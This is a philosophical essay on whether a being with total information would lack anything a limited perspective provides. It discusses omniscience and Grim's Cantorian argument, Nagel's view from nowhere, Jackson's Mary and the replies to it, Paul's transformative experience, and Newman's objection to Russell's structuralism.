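# Whether an agent with total information would benefit from a limited perspective

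## What total information and limited perspective mean

An agent has total information when it knows every truth that anyone could state without reference to a point of view. It has a limited perspective when it has access to the world from one position and some truths are unavailable from there. Philosophers have often asked whether a being with total information would lack anything that an ordinary person, with one body and one place in the world, has.

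A being with a complete description of the world would know the position of every particle at every moment, the state of every brain, and the score of every football match, past and future. Nobody could tell it a new fact of that sort. It might still wonder what coffee tastes like, because a full record of coffee's chemistry and of what happens in drinkers' brains may not include the taste. If it lives in that world, it might also wonder which of the creatures in the description it is. It might be unable to swim, and it might sometimes wish it didn't already know how a match ends.

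### Omniscience and Laplace's intelligence

The standard definition of complete knowledge comes from work in the philosophy of religion on what it would take for God to know everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* defines S as omniscient if and only if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. (A proposition is what a sentence states, which can be true or false.) This means S also knows which propositions are false, because for every false proposition there is a true one stating that it is false.

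In *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, the philosopher Patrick Grim (1983) noted that a being with contradictory beliefs could know every truth and still believe falsehoods. He therefore required an omniscient being to believe all and only truths, and to know whatever it believes. The Stanford entry treats the ban on false beliefs as unnecessary, on the assumption that nobody can believe the denial of what they know. For an ideal knower, including the ban does no harm. Grim also observed that omniscience is the counterpart, in knowledge, of the actual world, since the being believes a proposition exactly when it holds in the actual world.

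Total information is a slightly weaker condition than omniscience. There may be truths that a thinker can express only from a point of view, such as what a patient grasps on realising "I am in the hospital". Total information excludes these truths, while omniscience may require them, depending on what counts as a proposition. Some philosophers have therefore redefined omniscience relative to perspectives.

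A being with total information can serve as a test case even for people who do not believe in God. When an ordinary person fails to know something, the cause may be a shortage of time, instruments or intelligence, and it is often hard to tell which. A being that already has all the facts has none of these shortages, so if it still lacks something, more facts of the same kind will not supply it.

Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902) described such a knower without theology in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. The book is the English version of an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse these data. For this intelligence, which later writers call Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace took astronomy as his model. Clairaut had calculated when Halley's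 comet would return in 1759, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and Laplace thought that a molecule of air moves just as regularly as a planet. He held that probability depends partly on our knowledge and partly on our ignorance, so the demon would have no use for it.

Laplace's demon works out the future from the present, so it needs a world in which each state follows from the one before. An omniscient being needs only for there to be truths about the future, and Thomas Aquinas held that God does not arrive at knowledge by deduction at all. Other philosophers deny that there is much about the future to know. Peter Geach, for example, thought there is no future to be known apart from present trends and tendencies. Total information includes whatever truths there are about the future, however the being comes to know them.

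### Description from no position

A complete description of this kind could contain nothing that depends on where the describer stands or which senses the describer has. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) describes how physics approached such a description in three steps. People first notice that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then see that the properties that cause perceptions also affect other things and can exist when nobody perceives anything, so the true nature of those properties need not resemble how they appear. Finally, they try to describe that nature without mentioning how anything looks, feels, smells, tastes or sounds. Creatures with quite different senses could share the result if they could follow the mathematics.

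Nagel points to Bernard Williams's account of the same idea, which Williams called the absolute conception of reality, in a 1978 book on Descartes. Cottingham's *Pure Enquiry, the Absolute Conception, and Convergence* traces Williams's reasoning. Williams thought knowledge is "of what is there anyway", as the milk is in the fridge whether or not someone opens the door. But whenever we try to say what is there, we produce another representation of it, and we have no independent standpoint from which to pick out the right one. In Descartes's system, God supplies that standpoint, because the world as it seems to God must be the world as it really is. Williams rejected the theology and replaced God's view with the description on which scientific investigators would converge because it contains no concepts that reflect "merely a local interest, taste or sensory peculiarity".

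Cottingham doubts that Descartes would have accepted the picture of God as a spectator, since Descartes held that God understands and wills the world in a single act. This objection challenges Williams's reading of Descartes but does not undermine the ideal of description.

The ideal is better known by the title of Nagel's later book, *The View from Nowhere*, which describes considering the world from a vantage point that is "nowhere in particular". Nagel thinks such a view leaves something out. In the 1979 lecture he had already argued that the objective conception of the world meets limits "that could not be overcome by any objective intelligence, however powerful". His example is a cockroach eating scrambled eggs. We could have a very full objective account of the animal's sense of taste and still not know exactly how the eggs taste to it. Yet Nagel adds that a being with total imaginative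 power could understand it all, which suggests that the objective intelligence lacks a power of imagination and that more facts could not make up for this.

An objective account can describe a point of view, though not from that point of view. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review of Nagel's book, Williams pointed out that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding and does not apply directly to things. Hilary Putnam, in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, raised a related objection. If it is a fact that in a certain perspective John referred to an object, then the absolute conception must include the whole fact, with John, the object, the perspective and the relation between them. Putnam thought this awkward for Williams, because he took the absolute conception to be written in the vocabulary of physics, and facts about what people refer to would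 then have to reduce to physics. Total information is not restricted to that vocabulary. A being with total information knows that the mug looks brown to Jones from the doorway, but it may still lack something that Jones has by standing there.

### Kinds of knowledge

The definition of omniscience mentions only propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. Experiential knowledge is knowledge of what an experience is like, and people usually gain it by having the experience. The best-known test case is Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. Self-locating knowledge is knowledge of who, where or when one is. An amnesiac called Jones can read in the newspaper that Jones is in the hospital without realising that the story is about him.

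Practical skill is different again. The being with the complete description knows every truth about how swimmers move, including which movements would keep its own body afloat, if it has one. Some philosophers hold that knowing how to swim just is knowing such truths in a practical way. But they still have to explain "in a practical way", because a person can learn any number of these truths from a book and still be unable to swim.

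Understanding is the hardest to separate from knowledge of facts. A student may memorise every line of a proof and not see why the theorem holds. The being with total information knows every truth of the form "p because q", so it has every explanation, but it might still store these truths without understanding them. The literature on omniscience contains a version of this worry. Aquinas said that God sees all things together, whereas David Hunt has suggested that some of God's knowledge could be dispositional, meaning that God has it without having it in mind. The definition of total information is compatible with either view.

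### What makes a perspective limited

A chess player and a spectator on opposite sides of a board see the position from different angles, but both see every piece, so neither misses any information about the game by sitting on one side. A poker player also sees the table from one seat, but she cannot see the other players' cards.

People in the same place can still have different partial information. Laplace gives the example of three urns, A, B and C, one of which contains only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who knows only this should put the probability of drawing a black ball from C at 1/3. Someone who also knows that A contains white balls should put it at 1/2, and someone who knows that both A and B contain white balls can be certain of drawing a black one.

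A perspective can also mean a particular body or social position. A wheelchair user learns which shops in a town she can get into, which neighbours who walk up the steps seldom notice. The complete description can include all such facts, but people dispute whether living in her position gives her something that the list of shops does not contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Farmer thinks that defining omniscience in terms of propositions leaves out "marginalized and maligned" forms of knowledge, including the knowledge of other people that comes with personal relationships.

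An agent has a limited perspective in the strict sense when it occupies a position that keeps it from knowing some truths. A poker player has one because she can't see her opponents' cards, while a chess player, who can see the whole board, does not, at least as far as the game goes. An agent with total information, as defined here, can still have a body, a history and an address.

### The completeness question and the value question

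The completeness question is whether total information leaves anything out, and the value question is whether an agent could ever do better with less information. If total information does leave something out, it does not follow that an agent could do better with less, though the inference is easy to make.

Suppose a visitor has an accurate map of a city that shows every street and doorway but not where she is. She needs a dot marking her location, and she can add it without erasing anything. Her need for the dot gives her no reason to prefer a map that shows only half the streets. Similarly, the being that has never tasted coffee has a reason to try some, but no reason yet to forget any of the chemistry it knows.

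The inference also fails in the other direction. A teacher who marks exams without seeing the students' names may mark more fairly. The names are ordinary facts that any complete description would include, so this possible gain from ignorance has nothing to do with knowledge that only a located or experiencing being can have. A perfectly rational teacher might gain nothing, because she could presumably read the names and disregard them. We also have to specify who benefits, which in this case is the students.

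Theologians in the tradition of St Anselm assumed that it is better to have total knowledge. Anselm held that God is whatever it is better to be than not to be, and he thought it better to know than not to know. Yujin Nagasawa has since proposed a weaker view, that a perfect being has the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence. Such a being might not know some truths, because knowing them would reduce its power or its goodness.

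### Whether anything could know every truth

Total information may be impossible for a reason unrelated to experience or location. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), Grim argued that there is no set of all truths, using Georg Cantor's theorem that any set has more subsets than members. Suppose someone claims that a set T contains all truths. If T had only three members, t₁, t₂ and t₃, it would have eight subsets, counting the empty one and T itself. For each subset there is a truth about whether t₁ belongs to it, which makes eight truths, more than the three in T.

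An infinite T fares no better. Suppose that a rule f assigns to each truth t in T a subset f(t), and that no subset goes without a truth. Now form the subset D of those truths that do not belong to their own assigned subset:

D = {t ∈ T : t ∉ f(t)}

Suppose T is a set of all truths, and a rule f assigns each truth in T a subset of T so that every subset is assigned to at least one truth. Let D be the set of truths in T that do not belong to their assigned subsets. Some truth d must have D as its assigned subset, so f(d) = D. But then d belongs to D exactly when it does not, so no such rule exists, and T has more subsets than members. Since there is a different truth about each subset, T must leave some truths out. If an omniscient being's knowledge would have to form a set of all truths, there can be no omniscient being.

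Alvin Plantinga replied in a published correspondence, *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993). He granted that there is no set of all truths but asked why knowing every truth should require one, since it makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or not true even though there is no set of all propositions. Grim then rebuilt the argument using properties and relations instead of sets. He paired each truth with a property that applies to some truths, then considered the property of being a truth to which its paired property does not apply. The same contradiction follows.

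Plantinga denied that there is always such a property. He admitted that it seems as if there should be one, but he found Grim's conclusion harder to accept. He also thought Grim could not state that conclusion coherently, because the claim that no proposition is about all propositions is itself about all propositions. Grim objected that mathematicians rely on constructions of this type, and that Plantinga had no rule for deciding which of them to reject. The two agreed that the problem affects every claim of the widest generality, not only claims about omniscience.

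The disagreement has continued. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's criticism decisive. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, rejects Grim's argument, claiming that being a truth is not a legitimate sortal property, roughly a property that marks off a kind of thing one can count. Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, still regards the logical difficulties as a nearly conclusive argument against omniscience. Plantinga seems right that Grim's conclusion is hard to assert, but the contradiction remains, so we have to give up something that looks true.

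Most questions about total information do not depend on the being having literally every truth. To ask whether it knows the taste of coffee, we need only suppose that it has all the impersonal truths about coffee and the people who drink it. The truths that Grim's argument generates, about which truths belong to which sets, would not help it know the taste. Grim reserves the word "omniscience" for knowledge of everything. If it meant knowing all that a being of one's own kind can know, he argues, any stone would be omniscient. That is a fair point about the word, but total information need not be omniscience in his sense. Nagel considered a similar doubt about pursuing an objective understanding of the mind. He believed that this understanding could never be complete, but said that abandoning the pursuit for that reason would be like giving up axiomatization in mathematics because it cannot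 be complete.

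## The argument that complete physical knowledge leaves out experience

Nagel raised a similar difficulty about bats in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), five years before his cockroach example. Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their shrieks to tell how far away things are, how big they are and how they move. Nagel assumed that bats have experiences, which for him meant that there is something it is like to be a bat. But sonar does not work like any human sense, so he saw no reason to suppose that it feels like one. He wanted to know what being a bat is like for the bat. A person who imagines having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic learns, at best, what it would be like for her to live as a bat does.

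Physicists can explain lightning without mentioning how it looks to anyone. Nagel thought experience is different, because one can grasp what an experience is like only from a point of view similar to that of the creature having it. He meant a type of point of view, which many creatures can share, so one person can often tell what another is feeling. He thought nobody yet understood how physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

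### Fred and Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson wanted a firmer conclusion than Nagel's. He read Nagel as saying that bats are too unlike us for us to work out their experiences from our own, and he pointed out that physicalists make no special claims about how well people can do this. His own argument begins with an imaginary man, Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If someone blindfolds him and shuffles the tomatoes, he can later sort them into the same two groups. He explains that he sees two colours, as different to him as yellow and blue.

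Scientists examine Fred and find that his optical system separates two groups of wavelengths in the red part of the spectrum. They could learn every physical fact about his eyes, brain and behaviour without finding out what the extra colour looks like. Suppose surgeons then learn to give everyone a visual system like his. People would say that at last they were going to know what Fred had been talking about. Jackson concluded that before the operation they had all the physical information about Fred but did not know everything about him.

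Jackson's example of Mary makes the same point with ordinary colours. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows all the physical facts about people and their surroundings, in a wide sense of "physical" that includes completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the facts about what causes what. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red.

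Other philosophers had told similar stories. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers, much like Laplace's demon, who knows the exact structure of ammonia. The archangel could predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose, but could not know how it smells without smelling it or being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* includes two closer precedents. Nicholas Maxwell wrote in 1965 that a complete physicalist description omits what it is like to be alive and experiencing the world. In the same year as Jackson, Howard Robinson described a deaf scientist who knows every physical process involved in hearing.

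### What Mary's case would prove

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, restated the argument in reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland. With its steps written out, it runs:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. On her release, she learns something about other people, namely what it is like for them to see red.
3. So before her release, she did not know everything about other people.
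4. So there are truths about other people that the complete physical account leaves out.
5. So physicalism is false.

The argument moves from an epistemic conclusion about what Mary knew (step 3) to a metaphysical conclusion about what the world contains (step 5), which needs more support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, the argument assumes that if truths about experience cannot be deduced from physical truths by reasoning alone, then the physical truths do not make them true. Many physicalists reject this assumption because water could not have been anything other than H₂O, yet chemists needed experiments to discover that it is H₂O. Facts about experience might depend on physical facts just as strictly, even if Mary could not work out the connection in her room.

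Only the epistemic conclusion matters for whether a complete physical description supplies everything there is to know. If Mary lacked some knowledge about other people, then it does not, even if what she lacked was knowledge of something physical.

According to Jackson, Mary's discovery is about other people's experience of red. Before her release there were no facts about her own experience for her to know, because she had never seen red. But her friends had been seeing it all along, and she now realises that she had been missing something about them. Jackson's argument does not depend on her being unable to imagine red, since physicalists should expect her to know what it is like without having to imagine anything. He also found it "very hard to believe" that she could have gained this knowledge by drawing more inferences from what she already knew.

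Total information covers more than Mary's science, because it would also include any non-physical truths there are. Churchland argued that Jackson's reasoning would refute dualism too. If a dualist, who believes that minds have non-physical properties, lectured Mary over her television about qualia, the features of experiences that make up what they are like, she would still seem to learn something from seeing the tomato. Jackson replied that the lectures could tell her only some things about qualia, for instance that the one for yellow differs from the one for blue nearly as much as white differs from black. That would be structural knowledge, which is knowledge of how things relate to one another but not of what they are like. If Jackson is right about the lectures, Mary would still learn something even if she began with total information.

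His reply weakens his argument, though. If lectures cannot convey some facts about qualia, a physicalist can say the same about some physical facts. Torin Alter objected that Jackson had given no reason to think that Mary could learn every physical fact from lectures. If she could not, step 1 is false and the argument does not refute physicalism. But total information would still leave out what Mary learns when she sees the tomato.

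### Abilities and acquaintance

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis agreed that something important happens to Mary but denied that she learns a fact. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis accepts that no lesson in physics or physiology will teach someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, what it is like. But he takes gaining information to mean ruling out possibilities, and he thinks that tasting Vegemite rules out none. Instead, the taster gains the ability to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict by imagining it whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising.

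Lewis compares people to a machine with two separate parts. One part stores verbal information and reasons with it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. There is no reason to expect the machine to make a template from a verbal description alone. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, it lacks an ability rather than information, or at most lacks the information "in usable form".

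If Lewis is right, a being with total information that has never seen red lacks an ability rather than information, like a being that knows every truth about swimming but cannot swim.

Jackson objected that Mary would gain more than abilities. Suppose she once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she says she now knows what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must be wondering whether she has learned a fact about other people. This is a good description of how someone in her place might think, but it may not trouble Lewis much. Mary knows that her brain is now in the same state as her friends' brains when they look at tomatoes. Her worry makes sense only if people in the same physical state might have different experiences,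 and Lewis would deny that they could.

Earl Conee's 1994 objection does not depend on other minds. Suppose Mary has no visual imagination. While she stares at the tomato, she surely knows what it is like to see red, although she cannot picture it once she looks away. Conversely, a person might be able to imagine a shade she has never seen, halfway between two she has seen, without having done so yet. She has the ability, but it seems wrong to say she already knows what the shade is like. These cases count heavily against Nemirow's version, which, as Cath notes in *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), mentions only the ability to imagine. Lewis can still say that Mary would recognise the colour if she saw it again.

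Conee himself proposes that Mary becomes acquainted with red, just as a person who has read every guidebook to Sydney becomes acquainted with the city only when she goes there. *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*, a later defence of the proposal, goes further. It treats knowing what an experience is like as familiarity with its qualities, and holds that being familiar with them is just having the experience. On this view, a being with total information has every fact but still lacks a kind of knowledge, because no description can replace the experience.

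Brie Gertler has objected that the acquaintance view doesn't explain why we must have an experience to know it well, when we can know most physical things quite well by learning facts about them. A dualist can say that experiences are different because they have special, non-physical properties, but a physicalist needs another explanation. The view also has trouble accounting for what Mary seems to learn about her friends' experiences, since she is acquainted only with her own.

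Cath suggests that both proposals capture at most one meaning of "knowing what it is like". In another sense, to know what it is like to see red is to know an answer to the question "What is it like to see red?", just as knowing where the station is means knowing an answer to "Where is the station?". An answer is a proposition, so someone who knows it knows that something is so. In *Lewis on materialism and experience*, Stoljar considers a related objection, that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. If it is, Mary could not gain know-how without also learning that something is so.

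Lewis may have a reply. In *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, Schwarz observes that almost everyone takes the hypothesis to deny that Mary gains any knowledge that something is so. He argues that whether it does depends on what Lewis meant by "information". If Lewis meant only that Mary rules out no possibilities, she could perhaps gain a new belief about a fact she already knew.

### New concepts for old facts

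Brian Loar developed a view of this kind in *Phenomenal States* (1990). Suppose that a woman sees the same man on her bus every morning. She has also read that the mayor supports a new bridge. When a friend mentions that the man is the mayor, she can think "that man supports the bridge". The thought is new to her, but she had already read about the fact that makes it true. Loar thinks that something similar happens to Mary. In her room she knew about a certain brain state by its scientific name. After seeing the tomato, she can also recognise that state from the inside as "that kind of experience". Philosophers call this new way of thinking about the state a phenomenal concept. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, describe Loar's view as one version of the phenomenal concept strategy, which physicalists use against several arguments.

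The comparison with the bus helps physicalists less than it seems to. The woman has two ways of thinking of one man because he has two properties, his familiar face and his office. If Mary has two ways of thinking of one brain state, it seems that the state must also have two properties, one of which she learns about only when she sees red. Loar replied that a phenomenal concept picks out the brain state directly, not by way of some further property. Livingston, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance*, thinks that we still have no good account of such direct contact, or of how it could justify what people believe about their experiences. Non-physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts have the same problem. Derek Ball rejects the view for a different reason, arguing that Mary already had the concept in her room and so cannot gain it by leaving.

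If Loar is right, a being with total information knows every fact but may be unable to think about some of them in the way an experiencing creature does. Whether it then fails to know a truth depends on whether two ways of thinking about the same fact count as two truths. If they do, "red is like that" is separate from anything in the scientific account, and total information does not include it because a thinker can express it only from a point of view. Otherwise, total information already includes it.

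### Whether Mary would learn anything

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his alternative ending to her story, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), her captors show her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She sees through the trick at once, because she knows that bananas are yellow. She explains that she had already worked out exactly how yellow and blue things would affect her nervous system, including which thoughts they would cause, so she could identify the colour from her own reactions. Dennett suspects that people find this incredible because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal about colour, rather than everything, as the story requires.

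That is a fair warning about every argument that begins with a being who knows everything. But Mary's recognising that the banana is blue does not show that she already knew what blue is like. A colour-blind person with the right instrument could also tell that the banana is blue. Mary uses her own reactions as the instrument, and she might still be finding out what blue is like as she looks. Dennett can answer that once she knows all her reactions in advance, down to the smallest, she has nothing more to find out. But this answer relies on his theory that an experience consists of such reactions, which anyone persuaded by Jackson's argument will reject.

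Jackson later gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons from the causes of Mary's knowledge. When she sees red, the experience leaves a memory trace, and a complete explanation of how she comes to know what red is like would mention only physical causes. He proposes a rough rule that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. By this rule, what Mary learns should not go beyond the physical facts. He now thinks someone could, in principle, deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. He compares this to working out an object's motion from a list of its positions at each moment, which is possible if motion is nothing more than being in different places at different times.

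Jackson then has to explain why almost everyone thinks that Mary learns something new. He answers that the senses give us complicated information unusually easily. A traveller landing in Chicago who wants to know whether the weather is typical for the season has to collect and compare many records. Jackson thinks that seeing red gives us information that is just as relational, about what is going on inside us, but all at once, the way we usually learn something simple, such as that a thing is round. We therefore mistake it for information about a simple quality, and since no physical quality fits, we suppose there must be a non-physical one.

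The rule about causes supports physicalism better than it supports the claim that Mary, while still in her room, could have worked out what red is like. Loar could accept everything Jackson says about causes and still hold that no deduction would have given her the new concept. Jackson's later account may explain why the deduction seems impossible, but he does not carry it out. Dennett and the later Jackson hold that a good enough reasoner would need only total information. Lewis holds that the reasoner would still lack an ability, Conee an acquaintance, Loar a concept, and the early Jackson a fact. It seems more likely than not that Mary gains something, but much less clear that she gains a fact.

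### Whether the gain requires knowing less

Mary loses no information when she leaves her room. She still knows all her neuroscience, and she now also knows what red looks like. If she learned a truth about other people on her release, then the room had limited her perspective by keeping her from knowing it. She may need eyes and a physical location to see a tomato, but having them does not require her to forget anything.

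Mary may not need to see anything red to learn what red is like. Lewis allows that artificially implanted "counterfeit traces" of an experience would do as well as the experience. Jackson came to agree, writing that false memory traces are enough. If so, a surgeon could teach Mary what red is like by giving her brain the trace that seeing a tomato would have left, and a being with total information could know what red is like without ever having looked at anything. The stricter version of the acquaintance view rules this out, because it holds that the knowledge consists in having the experience. The being would then have to see red, but it could do so without losing any knowledge.

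Some experiences prevent others. After the operation that gives everyone Fred's eyesight, people might no longer be able to see all ripe tomatoes as the same colour, but they could remember what that had been like and would not have lost any facts. Seeing red does not require ignorance of anything, whereas fear seems to involve uncertainty for as long as it lasts. Whether an all-knowing mind could know what fear is like is therefore a separate and harder question.

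Jackson also distinguished what Mary gains from knowledge that only one person can have. If we had Fred's operation, we would learn what his extra colour looks like, but we still would not be Fred, so we could not know, as he does, "it is I myself who is seeing this". Jackson thought physicalists and their opponents should both accept that no amount of information about Fred would give us this self-locating knowledge.

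### Choosing an experience one has never had

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that lacking experiential knowledge can also prevent people from making certain choices rationally. Villiger's survey *Transformative Experience* explains that, for Paul, an experience can transform us epistemically, by teaching us something we could not have learned without it, and personally, by radically changing our point of view. Becoming a parent, her best-known example, does both. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, Paul claims that you cannot learn from other people's testimony what it will be like to be you after you have a child.

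On the usual theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child and knows she has a 90 per cent chance of having a healthy one. If the value of that outcome depends on what being a parent is like for her, and she cannot know this beforehand, she has no number to multiply by 0.9. Her preferences may also change once she is a parent. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether she should go only by the preferences she has when she decides.

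Testimony may be more useful than Paul suggests. Cath argues that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees, and that we can have partial knowledge of experiences we have never had, including those of people whose lives are very different from ours. A prospective parent who has spent a month looking after her sister's baby presumably knows something of what being a parent is like.

With total information the woman would be in a better position still. She would know how she would rate her life as a parent, and also how she would have rated it without children, if there is a fact about that. She could then choose the life with the higher rating. But each rating would reflect the preferences she had in that life, so she would still have to decide which preferences to go by. She would also be acting on a rating she could not yet understand from experience. According to *Rational preference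 in transformative experiences*, Paul thinks that adapting decision theory to handle these cases leads us to choose in a way that conflicts with our authenticity. Having less information would not help her with either problem.

One reply to Paul is that people can often rank their options without knowing what the new experience would be like. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, attributes this reply to several authors. Someone with a severe allergy to durian can refuse the fruit without knowing how it tastes, because no taste would be worth the allergic reaction. Similarly, a woman might decide against having a child now because pregnancy would endanger her life. The reply works when other considerations settle the choice regardless of what the experience would be like. It is less helpful if she is healthy, has enough money and has no strong reason either way, because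 her choice may then depend mainly on what being a parent would be like.

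## How much relations and structure alone can tell

Jackson allowed that lectures could teach Mary how much one colour experience differs from another, though not what any of them is like. Bertrand Russell had earlier taken a similar view of the physical world outside people's minds, arguing in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science gives us knowledge only of its structure. If he was right, a complete science would leave out much more than what red looks like.

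### Russell's claim and Newman's objection

Russell's argument begins with perception. When a woman hears two different notes at once, two different physical stimuli must have reached her ear. The notes form a series from low to high, so the stimuli that cause them must also form a series in some respect. So she can work out how the stimuli are ordered, but not what they are like in themselves. Russell thought physicists could do without the rest, since "nothing in physical science ever depends on the actual qualities".

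The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared knowledge of structure alone to what "a blind man could be told about a picture". He explained that a drawing of dots and lines has the same structure as a group of people if each person matches one dot and a line joins two dots exactly when those two people know each other. But people and their relationships are nothing like dots and lines, and a stranger who found the drawing could not tell whether it represented friendships or railway lines.

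Newman thought this made Russell's claim almost empty. If we knew which relation arranges the physical world, we would know more than its structure. So Russell can say only that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure.

Suppose the world consists of three things, a spoon, a coin and a pebble, and science tells us only that some relation arranges them in a chain, a–b–c. Russell's logic counts any set of pairs as a relation. We can therefore pair the spoon with the coin and the coin with the pebble, and leave the spoon and the pebble unpaired:

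R = { {spoon, coin}, {coin, pebble} }

This relation forms a chain with the coin in the middle, and two others form chains with the spoon or the pebble in the middle. Three things make three possible pairs, and a relation can include or omit each pair, so there are eight such relations. One joins no pairs, three join one pair, three join two pairs and so form chains, and one joins all three pairs. Whatever pattern scientists report among the three things, some relation has it, so learning that they form a chain under some relation tells us only that there are three of them.

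The same reasoning works for any number of things. If a drawing has n dots and a world has n objects, we can match the objects to the dots in any order and let R hold between two objects whenever a line joins their dots. The objects then have the structure in the drawing. Newman concluded that, on Russell's view, we could discover only how many things are in the unperceived world, which is clearly less than physicists know.

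### Which relations count

Newman thought it would not help to rule out relations that aren't real, such as one made just by pairing a spoon with a coin. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. If we already know one structure that the world has, we can name each thing by its place in it. Suppose we name our three things α, b and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" joins α to b and b to γ, but not α to γ. This relation is silly but not fictitious, and it forms the chain.

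So Russell would have to rule out trivial relations as well. Many philosophers would now say that the claim should cover only natural relations, such as distance and causation, which mark real similarities in the world or appear in its laws. The claim that three things form a chain under a natural relation could easily be false, so it tells us something. But a natural relation and an arbitrary one can have exactly the same pattern, so we need some knowledge that is not structural to tell which relations are natural. Newman thought it absurd that "importance" would then have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, but this seems less absurd than concluding that physicists can discover only how many things there are.

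Melia and Saatsi added the words "it is physically necessary that" to the structural claim to try to avoid restricting the relations. A chain that exists only because someone has listed the right pairs would then not be enough to make the claim true. However, Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that their solution works only with the restriction they had rejected.

Newman preferred to start from a relation that people know directly. We perceive that a flash and a bang happen close together, so we know what closeness is and can say that events we don't perceive are close together too. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell conceded Newman's point but already had this solution available, because he held that we perceive some relations. Scholars disagree about what Russell conceded. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*,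 thinks a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of Russell's letter to Newman of April 1928.

This repair has problems too. Nobody perceives how the parts of an atom are related, so we have to extend to them an idea that we got from perceiving things like flashes and bangs. Newman also saw that once Russell admits direct knowledge of one thing that is not structural, he needs a reason not to admit more.

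Keeping only the words for what people can observe is not enough. A Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, does this by replacing each theoretical term in a theory, such as "electron", with "something or other that...". *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) applies Newman's reasoning to these sentences. Roughly, a Ramsey sentence is true whenever the theory fits what people observe and the right number of unobserved things exist, so it gives very little information about what those things do.

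Some structuralists still defend their view. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) replies that Newman has not shown structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relation or other has a given structure, which tells us only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, which tells us a good deal, though not which object is which. In the example, we would know that one thing is between the other two but not that it is the coin. The second reading is a more sensible view of science, but something besides structure must still settle which relations we are talking about.

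An agent with total information knows far more than pure structure. It knows which events cause which, and that the coin is between the spoon and the pebble. Newman's objection would apply to it only if understanding words like "cause" and "between" required having perceived something.

### The inverted spectrum

Someone might know every relation between colours and still not know what the colours are like. In the seventeenth century, John Locke suggested that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Suppose Ann and Ben sort paint samples in the same way, use the same colour words and agree about which shades are most alike. But red things look to Ben the way green things look to Ann, and vice versa. They both learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, so neither notices the difference. If this could happen, the relations between colours would not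 determine what each colour is like.

Red, orange and yellow make another chain of three. Red is like orange, orange is like yellow, and red is less like yellow. If we exchange red and yellow, all of this stays true. Mathematicians call such an exchange an automorphism. If d(x, y) measures how different two colours look, an automorphism is a rearrangement f of the colours for which

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

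for every pair. Someone who knew only how different the three colours were from one another could not tell which end of the chain was red.

The full range of colours is less symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If vivid blue things looked to Ben as vivid yellow things look to Ann, he would presumably say that blue was the lighter colour, and people would notice. If each colour has its own pattern of relations to the others, swapping any two would change some relation.

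That is a good answer to the simplest version of the story, but Ben's experiences need not be a rearrangement of Ann's. He might see colours that Ann has never seen, like Fred's extra colour, arranged in the same pattern as hers. If only one station on a map of the London Underground has six lines meeting at it, anyone can pick it out, but the map does not show what the station looks like. Red might likewise have a unique place among the colours without that place determining how red looks.

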